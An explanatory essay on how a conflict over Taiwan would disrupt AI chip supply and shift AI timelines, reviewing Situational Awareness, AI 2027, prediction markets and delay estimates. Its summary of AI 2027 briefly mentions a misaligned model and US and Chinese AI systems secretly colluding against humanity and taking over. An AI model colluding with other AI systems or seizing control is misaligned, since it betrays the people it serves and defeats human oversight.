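# Taiwan in AI Scenarios, AI Timelines and AI Safety Strategy

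## Why does Taiwan matter to forecasts of advanced AI?

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. The Chinese government claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The dispute goes back to 1949, when the losing side in the Chinese Civil War retreated there and kept its own government. Taiwan has since become a democracy and the center of the world's chip industry. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds chips to other companies' designs, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and makes most of them on the island.

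Taiwan matters to forecasters because their forecasts depend heavily on compute, the computing power available for training AI models, running them and doing experiments. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will be able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, a level researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most timelines assume that compute will keep growing fast. A conflict that kept new chips from leaving Taiwan would break that assumption by abruptly shrinking the supply. Installed compute, meaning the AI chips already in data centers, would mostly keep working, since most of it is outside Taiwan.

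### From a chip design to a data center

Nvidia and AMD, two American companies that design and sell AI processors, own no factories for advanced chips and send their designs to TSMC. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer, which takes months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines for it, as Kumar notes in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource* (2026).

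Advanced packaging is the step after the fab, and it joins processor and memory chips into one finished AI chip. A large AI model moves enormous amounts of data between processor and memory, so a processor is of little use for this work without fast memory right beside it. Manufacturers then mount the finished chips on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and ship the servers to data centers.

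Design hardly depends on Taiwan, and the memory comes mainly from South Korea. Fabrication and packaging depend heavily on Taiwan. Server assembly is in between, because Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of it, but partly in plants abroad, and an assembly line is far easier to move than a fab.

Estimates of dependence on Taiwan vary with the measure used. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study of possible conflicts over Taiwan puts the island's share of world production capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 62%, based on 2024 data. The world total presumably includes the plants where Intel and Samsung make their own processors. Taiwan's share for less advanced chips is 31%. The study also puts TSMC's share of global foundry revenue, which is what customers pay contract manufacturers for chips of every grade, at 70%.

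The better-known figure is higher. Kumar credits TSMC with more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su* gives Taiwan roughly 90% of the "most advanced" ones. Neither source defines which chips it counts. Both probably use a narrower category than Bloomberg's, and TSMC has fewer rivals the more advanced the chips are. Kumar's figure is also for TSMC rather than Taiwan, and the two shares differ slightly now that TSMC has fabs in the United States.

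None of these numbers is a share of AI chips specifically. For Nvidia's chips, at least, 62% seems much too low an estimate of what a blockade would stop, because those TSMC makes in America have also been going to Taiwan before anyone can use them.

### What the Arizona fabs change

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build fabs in the United States. By July 2026 the first of its Arizona fabs was raising its output of 4-nanometer chips and contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026). (The nanometer figure names a generation of chip technology; smaller numbers are newer.) TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and it had begun to prepare the site for a fourth. Fabs start producing chips some time after equipment is moved in, so only the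 first Arizona fab is working for now.

That fab produced its first wafers for Blackwell, a family of Nvidia AI processors, in October 2025, and its first processors for the GB300, a later Blackwell product, in July 2026. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that the GB300 processors were still flown to Taiwan for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, had found the same reliance on Taiwan for packaging three weeks earlier.

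TSMC has started to address it. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Joseph Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026), though signing an agreement does not itself add capacity. David Feith, a former technology official on the US National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that month that rumors of the US no longer needing Taiwan "within 18 months" were wrong, and that the reliance would last for many years. *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Feith also wanted production of circuit boards and older kinds of chips to move to the US. Feith was arguing for more spending on Taiwan's defense and on American factories, and a prediction of long reliance helps that argument, but the packaging reports support his claim that the reliance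 won't end within 18 months.

AI chips made in Arizona count as American production in the statistics, but a blockade of Taiwan in mid-2026 would have left them unfinished because there was too little packaging capacity outside Taiwan. Forecasters can treat these chips as a reserve against a blockade only once enough of that capacity opens.

### Four ways to lose the chips

"Losing Taiwan", which forecasts often treat as one event, could mean any of four events that differ in how long the loss lasts and who ends up with the chips.

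In a blockade, China stops ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan without landing troops. In a quarantine, which is milder, the Chinese coast guard might inspect cargo in the name of customs enforcement and turn back only some of it. The fabs survive in both cases, but they need imported energy and materials to run. Bloomberg Economics expects that under a full blockade, stocks of chips elsewhere would run down within weeks, and that idle fabs might need months to resume exports after the blockade lifted. Bloomberg Economics assumes a one-year blockade to make its scenarios comparable, but says a real one would probably end much sooner.

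A war could wreck Taiwan's fabs, by accident or on purpose. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industry, so even accurate missiles might hit a fab. Cyberattacks could also cut off a fab's utilities, and engineers may not want to come to work under siege. Kumar mentions an article in a US Army journal in favor of bombing TSMC's fabs if China invades, and compares the idea to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands. If the fabs are wrecked, supply stays down until replacements are built elsewhere. In Bloomberg's model, output of advanced electronics falls by 60% in a blockade. In a war, when export controls and shipping disruption add to the shortage, output outside China falls by 75%.

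If China seized the fabs in working order, it could in principle gain the chipmaking capacity that other countries lost. This looks like the hardest of the four outcomes to achieve, because a fab needs foreign machines, a steady supply of parts and people who know how to run it. ASML has reportedly fitted its extreme ultraviolet machines with a switch that can disable them remotely, and US officials have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, adds that much of TSMC's edge reportedly lies in its engineers' knowledge and that China would have trouble winning their cooperation after a war.

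A settlement could leave Taiwan's chip factories intact. China might blockade Taiwan or take some outlying islands and then bargain. The LessWrong post suggests that the US might agree to loosen its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. A US government that did not take AGI seriously might consider this a minor concession. The world's supply of AI chips would hardly fall, but China would get more of them. Bloomberg Economics raises the possibility that Washington might instead extend its export controls to Taiwan if China gained control of the island's chip industry through unification.

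### Where the year 2027 comes from

In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the US knew "as a matter of intelligence" that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had ordered the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. People who cite this remark tend to leave out his caveat, which Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* also reported, that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. DW reported that Burns repeated both the claim and the caveat in a television interview later that month.

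Another reason for the focus on 2027 is that it is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Fox News also connects the year with the "Davidson window", a phrase that goes back to a 2021 warning from the top US commander in the region. According to Tom's Hardware, Burns and another intelligence chief told chip industry executives in a classified briefing in July 2023 that China could be prepared to move by 2027. The executives reportedly included the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Some AI writers had a further reason to notice the year because they expected AGI at about the same time. Leopold Aschenbrenner notes this overlap in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

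Later assessments distinguish between China's readiness to invade and its intention to do so. The Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times (2026). In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, and that Chinese officials see an invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this judgment with the common reading of Burns's statement, but the judgment fits what Burns actually said quite well. It also describes only current plans, which could change while China's military remains ready, for example in 2029.

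### How likely is an invasion or a blockade?

The LessWrong post cites Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, as giving about a 22% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post dates from between June 2025 and June 2026, since it gives Xi's age as 72. It calls the 22% perhaps a bit high and says that probably neither market counts blockades.

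*Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, cites a different 37%, which is the chance of an invasion within ten years according to about 800 forecasters. The source is probably a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its members' predictions, titled *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* Around December 2024, the question had 779 forecasters, and their pooled forecast was a 35% chance of an invasion before 2035. Joel McGuire, who forecasts conflicts as a hobby and has a strong record, gives a lower estimate of 25%.

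More recent numbers exist for most of these. The Metaculus question (casens, 2022) had 886 forecasters by November 2025. Two Manifold markets, *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* and *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, cover the same two dates as the LessWrong post. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks the price on Polymarket, where traders stake real money. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) covers blockades but has only 90 forecasters.

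| Event | Source | Date of figure | Odds | Does a blockade count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Metaculus | about July 2025 | 20% | No, separate question |
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Manifold | about July 2025 | 20% | Not without an attempt to invade |
| Invasion by end of 2027 | casens (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 10% | No, separate question |
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Orrery (Polymarket) | 29 July 2026 | 13% | Title names only invasion |
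| Invasion before 2030 | Metaculus | about July 2025 | 30% | No, separate question |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold | about April 2026 | 35% | Follows a linked Metaculus question |
| Invasion before 2035 | Metaculus | about July 2025 | 41% | No, separate question |
| Blockade before 2030 | Metaculus | mid-2025 | 40% | Yes |
| Blockade before 2035 | Metaculus | mid-2025 | 70% | Yes |

Metaculus's odds for 2027 halved in the second half of 2025, and Polymarket's were similar the following summer, at 13%. Manifold's odds for the period before 2030 have hardly changed. Taken at face value, Polymarket's 13% by the end of 2027 and Manifold's 35% before 2030 leave 22 points for 2028 and 2029, or about a one-in-four chance over those two years if nothing has happened by then. This estimate is rough because the forecasts come from different groups at different times. Still, forecasters seem to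 have pushed the danger back a couple of years without dismissing it.

The blockade odds are harder to trust. Bloomberg Economics gives a total blockade a low probability over five years because it would risk escalation into war without guaranteeing China control of the island. The 40% and 70% forecasts come from a small group and were the same in November 2025 as in the middle of that year, which suggests that few people were updating them. But even a much lower probability would matter, because a blockade would cut off the chip supply as surely as an invasion would. The odds of an invasion alone therefore understate the risk of a chip cutoff. Adding the two probabilities would overstate that risk, because an invasion would probably include a blockade.

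The LessWrong post also argues that most AI forecasts assume a conflict over Taiwan would be largely about AI. China has older reasons to act, including Xi's wish for a legacy and the fear that its power relative to the US will soon peak. Those reasons could lead to war before either government has given AGI much thought.

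## How do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 treat a conflict over Taiwan?

The two best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress both raise the prospect of a war over Taiwan, but neither discusses it at length. *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives it one short paragraph. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the following year, mentions it several times, but the war never happens in the story.

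### Aschenbrenner's paragraph on Taiwan

Aschenbrenner thinks AGI could arrive in about 2027 and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would follow quickly. He argues that a lead of even a few months might then decide who dominates militarily. At the end of the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that makes this case, he points to an "eerie convergence" between forecasts of AGI and the year by which China aims to be ready to invade Taiwan, and expects it to grow stronger as the world wakes up to AGI. He asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave the city. He sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race to AGI will take place during a world war, in which case "all bets are off."

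He doesn't discuss how such a war would affect the supply of chips, and the Berlin comparison is a little at odds with his claim, earlier in the same chapter, that China can compete without TSMC's best technology. Chinese fabs can make 7-nanometer chips, which he considers good enough, and he estimates that Huawei's 910B, a 7-nanometer AI chip, is only two to three times worse than Nvidia's chips on performance per dollar. He expects electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips will, and China builds power plants much faster than the US does. If he is right, China has no great need to capture TSMC, and an attack would make sense mainly as a way to deprive the Americans of its chips. But he admits that nobody knows how many 7-nanometer chips China can make.

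The attack that Situational Awareness describes most specifically is on data centers rather than Taiwan. In a footnote, it predicts that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's superintelligence data centers before the rival became invulnerable. Those data centers would mostly be in the US, and destroying them would remove installed compute, which a blockade of Taiwan can't do.

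An earlier chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, discusses TSMC more, but almost entirely as a company that needs to expand. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI chips took up less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024. He projects that they will need the equivalent of about all of that production by 2028, and four times as much by 2030. TSMC would have to build dozens of fabs at around $20 billion each, and he worries that the company is too cautious to try.

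The possibility of losing TSMC comes up once, in parentheses, where Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes American subsidies for domestic fabs as insurance against "the Taiwan contingency". Aschenbrenner would not spend much on them. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the data centers abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He would therefore put the data centers in the US and rely more on Japan and South Korea for new fabs.

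Situational Awareness compares Taiwan's chip production to uranium in two chapters, with alarm in one and relative calm in the other. The calmer view would be reasonable if the US could stockpile the chips it needed, since chips keep working after the supply stops. But Aschenbrenner's forecast requires the chip supply to grow several times over by 2030, which rules out relying on a stockpile. He doesn't give a forecast for a scenario in which TSMC stops shipping.

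### Taiwan in AI 2027, month by month

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. In the introduction they compare the exercise to the US military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan. They invent OpenBrain, the leading US AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart.

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026. It smuggles in Taiwanese chips despite American export controls, buys older chips and makes its own, which are about three years behind the leading ones. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's by about six months. China's leader decides to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent and build it a huge data center beside a nuclear power plant. Other members of the Communist Party discuss ways "to neutralize the West's chip advantage", including a blockade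 or a full invasion of Taiwan, but the leadership turns to espionage instead.

In AI 2027, Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's newest model in February 2027. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, but the standoff does not escalate further.

In AI 2027, an intelligence explosion is under way by August 2027, with AI systems doing most of the research on better AI. American companies hold 70% of the world's compute, and China's share has fallen to 10%. Some Chinese officials want to try to steal another model, while Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. Neither government takes any of these actions.

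The story splits in October, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's latest model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model, and AI 2027 never mentions Taiwan again. By November China is three months behind and so frightened that it offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, which the US president refuses. If fear of losing the AI race could drive China to attack Taiwan, it would probably do so at this point, but China keeps racing instead. The two countries' AI systems later reach a secret bargain at humanity's expense, and AI takes over in 2030.

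In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts the model down and loses its lead. The president responds by forcing the other American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which gives it five times as much as China has. The scenario comes closest to war in December 2027. China wants both sides to slow down, is considering war if the US refuses, and was "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". A footnote refers to a report that applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to AGI. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement without settling on one, the US tightens its export controls, and China doesn't invade. The two countries sign a treaty in July 2028. A month later, the scenario describes war as "averted for now", and fabs switch to making chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI systems.

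Nobody blockades or invades Taiwan in either ending of AI 2027, and the supply of chips is never interrupted. The speed of events might justify this, although AI 2027 doesn't make that argument. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months after the Chinese hawks call for action. American data centers would have kept the chips they already had, so an attack in August would probably have come too late to change much. An attack in mid-2026, when Party members raised the idea, would have had more time to take effect, but they had much less reason then to think that AI was worth a war.

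### Would the AI race make China attack?

In nearly all of these passages, China considers attacking Taiwan because it is losing at AI. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes *AI 2027* for this in a footnote, saying that China contemplates an attack "only in response to the US advantage in compute". That is almost right, but the word "anyway" in the December 2027 passage implies that China also had other reasons. The criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner, who treats taking Taiwan as something China already wanted and the race to AGI as an added danger.

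The best argument that AI could motivate an attack on Taiwan is in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, by Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), two researchers at Washington think tanks. They start from an old idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, since a war would cut off the supply of chips to China along with everyone else. Export controls have weakened that protection by denying China the best Taiwanese chips, while American AI companies depend on those chips more than ever. If Chinese leaders believed that the US was close to a breakthrough, they might try to slow the US down, much as Washington has tried to slow China.

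Such a motive would favor acting early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the US can achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, but after that TSMC's American plants may make a cutoff less damaging. American companies also keep installing chips, which a blockade couldn't remove. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that world investment in AI compute doubles every year. If chip shipments grow at the same rate, each year's chips roughly equal all the chips from earlier years, so if China waited a year, installed American compute would roughly double.

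One reply is that China would be destroying a source of its own chips. According to the LessWrong post, China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and in *AI 2027* smuggled Taiwanese chips help China keep its 12% share of the world's AI-relevant compute. If China waited, its own fabs would have time to improve and it would have less to lose.

The strength of this reply depends largely on American policy. The more Taiwanese-made chips the US lets China buy, the more China would lose in a war. In *AI 2027* the US tightens its export controls in August 2027 and again in December. By Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's reasoning, each tightening removes one of China's reasons for restraint, just as China is growing desperate.

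Powers-Riggs and Bresnick qualify their argument. They repeat that China wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons, and they doubt that outsiders know whether Xi Jinping thinks AGI is near. Beijing may regard talk of AGI as hype, since it has concentrated on applying AI in areas such as robotics. It also has a fragile economy and an army with little combat experience and recent corruption scandals. And it has found less dangerous ways to pressure the US, such as restricting exports of rare earth metals.

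For China to attack purely for the sake of the AI race, its leaders would therefore have to become convinced that AGI was coming and would be decisive, early enough for a loss of new chips to matter. It seems more likely that AI would affect the timing of an attack that China already had reasons to consider. Leaders' beliefs could matter as much as the facts, which is why The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to describing AI as a contest with a single winner. It argues that thinking of AI this way raises the risk of a US-China conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

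### What if the war comes first?

If China attacked for its older reasons instead, the disruption to AI would be only a side effect. The LessWrong post criticizes forecasters for neither telling readers that their models leave out such a war nor estimating how likely such a shock is. It doesn't object to the omission itself. Its main example is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust a model's results for factors outside the model, but the post finds no mention of a conflict in them. In another scenario that the post criticizes, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

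The author concedes that the argument is much weaker if AGI is close, so it matters what the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not) were somewhat later. The LessWrong author first wrote that the forecasters now expected the decisive acceleration in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, objected in the comments that this was misleading, and the LessWrong author then limited the claim to some of the forecasters.

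Since then their forecasts have moved closer again. They track a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's mid-year *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. AGI and superintelligence would come after the Automated Coder, though perhaps not long after.

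The group's newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the team thinks should happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040 in the scenario because a deal between the US and China delays it, so the date is not a much longer forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown".

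In the summary of its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project attributes its greater confidence to better modeling and evidence, and doesn't mention Taiwan or war. The forecasters may still have considered the risk of a war, but readers can't tell how much, if at all, it affects the median forecasts.

The omission could matter a good deal. Suppose a forecaster ignores war and gives a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by some date. If there is a 20% chance of an invasion before then, and any invasion would delay the milestone past the date, the true chance is 80% of 50%, or 40%. Market prices imply roughly a 20% to 25% chance of an invasion by mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median, depending on whether one uses the latest prices or the older, higher ones in the LessWrong post. They imply at least a 35% chance by mid-2030, Lifland's median, which would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by then to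 about a third. These corrections are too large, because an invasion shortly before the date would have little time to delay anything. Even so, a forecaster with Lifland's timelines has more reason to worry about Taiwan than one with Kokotajlo's.

An early war would also change the plot of *AI 2027*, as one commenter on the LessWrong post points out. If China invaded in January 2027, the US government would probably merge the leading AI companies immediately to make up for the missing chips. In the slowdown ending, that merger comes late and lets OpenBrain recover after pausing to deal with its misaligned model. If the merger had already happened, OpenBrain could not have used it to recover from a pause, and both countries might have kept racing anyway.

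### McCluskey's inspection blockade

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has sketched a conflict that starts for political reasons and involves no invasion. In April 2028, China surrounds Taiwan with its navy and threatens to seize or sink any departing ship that refuses inspection. Aircraft leaving Taiwan must land in mainland China for inspection before flying on. McCluskey calls this a blockade, though it is closer to a quarantine. Taiwan complies, and the US responds only with sanctions. Taiwan's trade falls by about 5% and its air travel by 20%.

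After six months of talks, Taiwan recognizes Beijing as its legitimate ruler and gives it a veto over new laws. Taiwan otherwise governs itself for ten years, after which Beijing takes more control, roughly as it did in Hong Kong. Near the end of that decade, superintelligent AI systems persuade most countries to adopt new forms of government, and the dispute loses its importance.

McCluskey tried to describe an outcome that was not a disaster, and he thinks the result is probably too optimistic. He puts the chance of a negotiated agreement without casualties at 25%. His alternatives include a war in which the US does little more for Taiwan than it has for Ukraine, and one in which American forces take part.

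Unlike in *AI 2027*, China's motives here have little to do with AI at first. McCluskey points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before it worried about semiconductors, although he wouldn't be surprised if chips soon became one of its main reasons for using force. During the inspections, China avoids seizing the chips that the US forbids it to buy, but hints that this restraint may not last. This would give China some control over the supply of AI chips without damaging any fabs.

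McCluskey says he is "pretty confused" about who would get the chips after that. The question is more pressing than his scenario suggests, because he puts superintelligence in the late 2030s, while Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder falls in the middle of McCluskey's six months of talks. If McCluskey were right about the talks and Kokotajlo about the Automated Coder, China would be deciding whether to keep letting the chips through just as AI companies stopped needing human programmers.

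## How much would losing Taiwan's chips slow AI progress?

A cutoff of Taiwan's chips would slow AI's improvement but not reverse it. Existing models would work as well as before, and AI companies could keep training new ones with the chips they have. But the companies depend on adding many chips every year to train bigger models, serve more customers and run more experiments.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute, would continue. It would probably slow, though, because researchers need compute to run experiments on new methods.

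### A rough calculation of the delay

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Each year, factories would make about 1.65 times as many chips as the year before, and the chips would be about 1.35 times as good. Europe 2031's more recent *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's, puts current growth at around 2.2-fold, close to what Dean projected.

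Suppose installed compute is 1 when the cutoff begins. In a normal year it would grow to 2.25, an addition of 1.25. If the world loses 90% of its new supply, it adds only 0.125 in the first year and ends the year with half the compute it would have had. After that, growth depends on how fast factories outside Taiwan expand their output. If their output doubles every year, they add 0.25 in the second year, 0.5 in the third and 1 in the fourth, so the total addition reaches 1.25 after about 3.4 years, a delay of about 2.4 years. If their output stays flat, the same addition takes ten years.

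| Share of new supply lost | Compute added in the first year | Years to add 1.25 if remaining output doubles yearly | Years to add 1.25 if it stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 4.3 | 20 |

A 90% loss of supply is a reasonable guess for 2026, because Dean puts TSMC's share of the relevant market at about 90% and the chips it makes in Arizona have still needed packaging in Taiwan. Keeping 10% of supply rather than 5% would shorten the delay by about a year even in the doubling case, so a modest packaging plant in Arizona could make a large difference.

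The delay is also longer for more distant goals. In the doubling case, growth that normally takes two years would take about five, a delay of about three years.

The table ignores chips that fail or become too old to be worth running. Over a year or two the error is small, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats OpenAI's chips as staying in use for several years. Over ten years the error is large. If one chip in eight dropped out each year, the losses would cancel a new supply of 0.125, and installed compute would never grow in the flat case.

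After a cutoff, the leading AI companies could still grow faster than the world's total AI compute by renting or buying chips from everyone else. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that these companies use a minority of that compute and have been expanding faster than the total. Dean expected the leading company's share to rise fourfold, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later. But a company with a fifth of the world's chips can grow at most fivefold by taking the rest, and its rivals would be bidding for the same ones.

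A cutoff in a few years might do less damage at first. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in compute will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet machines. At that rate, losing 90% of a year's new chips would leave the world with 18% less compute than expected at the end of the year, instead of 50% less. But the same shortage would make the lost fabs slower to replace.

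### How long would it take to replace TSMC?

Published estimates of the delay range from less than two years to fifteen years. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but doesn't say whether that means matching its technology or its volume. Twenty months looks much too short for matching its volume, since only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs was working six years after the company announced them. Governments would build with more urgency in a war, but they would have less help from TSMC.

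The post also cites a prediction that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". This covers far more than AI chips, and it depends on the loss of Taiwan's entire chip industry, including companies that supply fabs in other countries. The prediction is hard to reconcile with the many chip plants outside Taiwan, which have most of the world's capacity for less advanced chips. Output could fall that far only if most of those plants stopped too. Some might stop for lack of Taiwanese materials, but they would probably find other suppliers in less than 15 years.

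Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expect a delay of "years" but don't say how many. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had advised chip companies. The paper lists ten conditions that must all hold for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and one is avoiding a war that delays AGI past 2042. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would cause that delay at about 75%, which gives a 30% chance of both.

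The 40% includes an upward adjustment because they think progress toward AGI would itself make war more likely. The 75% depends heavily on their 2043 deadline. They assumed that if AGI came by then, it would probably come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to use a substantially lower estimate of the risk of derailment.

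### Could Samsung and Intel fill the gap?

Critics of this view answer that when the paper appeared, Samsung was perhaps one generation behind TSMC and Intel two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs. But they think the move would take years, because those fabs have no free capacity and engineers would have to adapt each design to a new process and then get it to produce enough working chips.

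A gap of one generation would be tolerable by itself. Dean attributes a 1.7-fold gain in performance to TSMC's move from its 4-nanometer process to its 3-nanometer process. Chips from one generation back would therefore be about 40% slower, which would roughly offset what AI companies gain from a normal year's growth in chip numbers.

Making enough chips is the harder problem, and TSMC's rivals have not been catching up. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, observed that companies with billions of dollars to spend had failed to catch TSMC when it was investing a little over $30 billion a year. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 alone, according to *TSMC's US$100 billion bet* (Chen, 2026).

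On the other hand, AI chips take up less factory space than their importance suggests. Dean estimated that they used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer production lines in 2023 and would not need more than about 40% by 2027. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers use much of the rest. AI companies could therefore get many chips from the remaining fabs by outbidding other buyers. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined AI researchers struggling to outbid Apple. Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so AI companies would probably outbid Apple today.

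They could not buy advanced packaging so easily. Dean thought that packaging and fast memory, rather than fabs, would limit the supply of AI chips through 2027. TSMC does most of the packaging, and the argument about Samsung's and Intel's generations doesn't account for that step. Packaging plants can expand quickly. TSMC's capacity reportedly grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but TSMC did this in Taiwan with its own engineers.

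If Taiwan's fabs were permanently lost, AI chip production seems more likely to take three to five years to return to its earlier level than 20 months or 15 years. This is a guess, and it depends heavily on how fast packaging could expand elsewhere.

### What happens to the fabs

The damage would be much smaller if the fabs survived and the rest of the world regained access to them. A two-month blockade might deprive AI companies of most of a year's chips, since the fabs would need months to restart, but nobody would have to build a replacement for TSMC.

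Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan itself would blow up the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. The threat would hardly deter China, and carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's economy, hurt morale and give the US less reason to fight for the island. Destroying the fabs would be about the worst outcome for AI progress. Yadav and Reason say TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, and every replacement would have to come from ASML.

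They consider sabotage more credible as a last resort. Workers could ruin photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, or contaminate the mirrors and lasers inside the extreme ultraviolet machines. Individual engineers might do this whatever their government decided. The damage might be repairable, but only with ASML's help. Sabotage might therefore set the world back a year or so if Taiwan held out, and as much as outright destruction would if Taiwan fell.

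Taiwan could also evacuate key staff to Japan or South Korea. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to move, so the government would have to identify the few with knowledge nobody else had and hold off the invasion long enough to get them out. Yadav and Reason think this is unlikely. They discuss evacuation as a way to deny China the fabs, but it would also help to replace the fabs. New ones elsewhere would be short of these people, so evacuating them might shorten the delay more than saving a building would.

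Even a peaceful takeover could reduce the supply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include cases in which the fabs keep running but sell to China, or in which investors stop paying for new ones because the future looks too uncertain. They add that fear of war alone might discourage investment in Taiwan.

### Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

A delay of two or three years in compute would not delay AI by the same amount, because progress doesn't come entirely from compute. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

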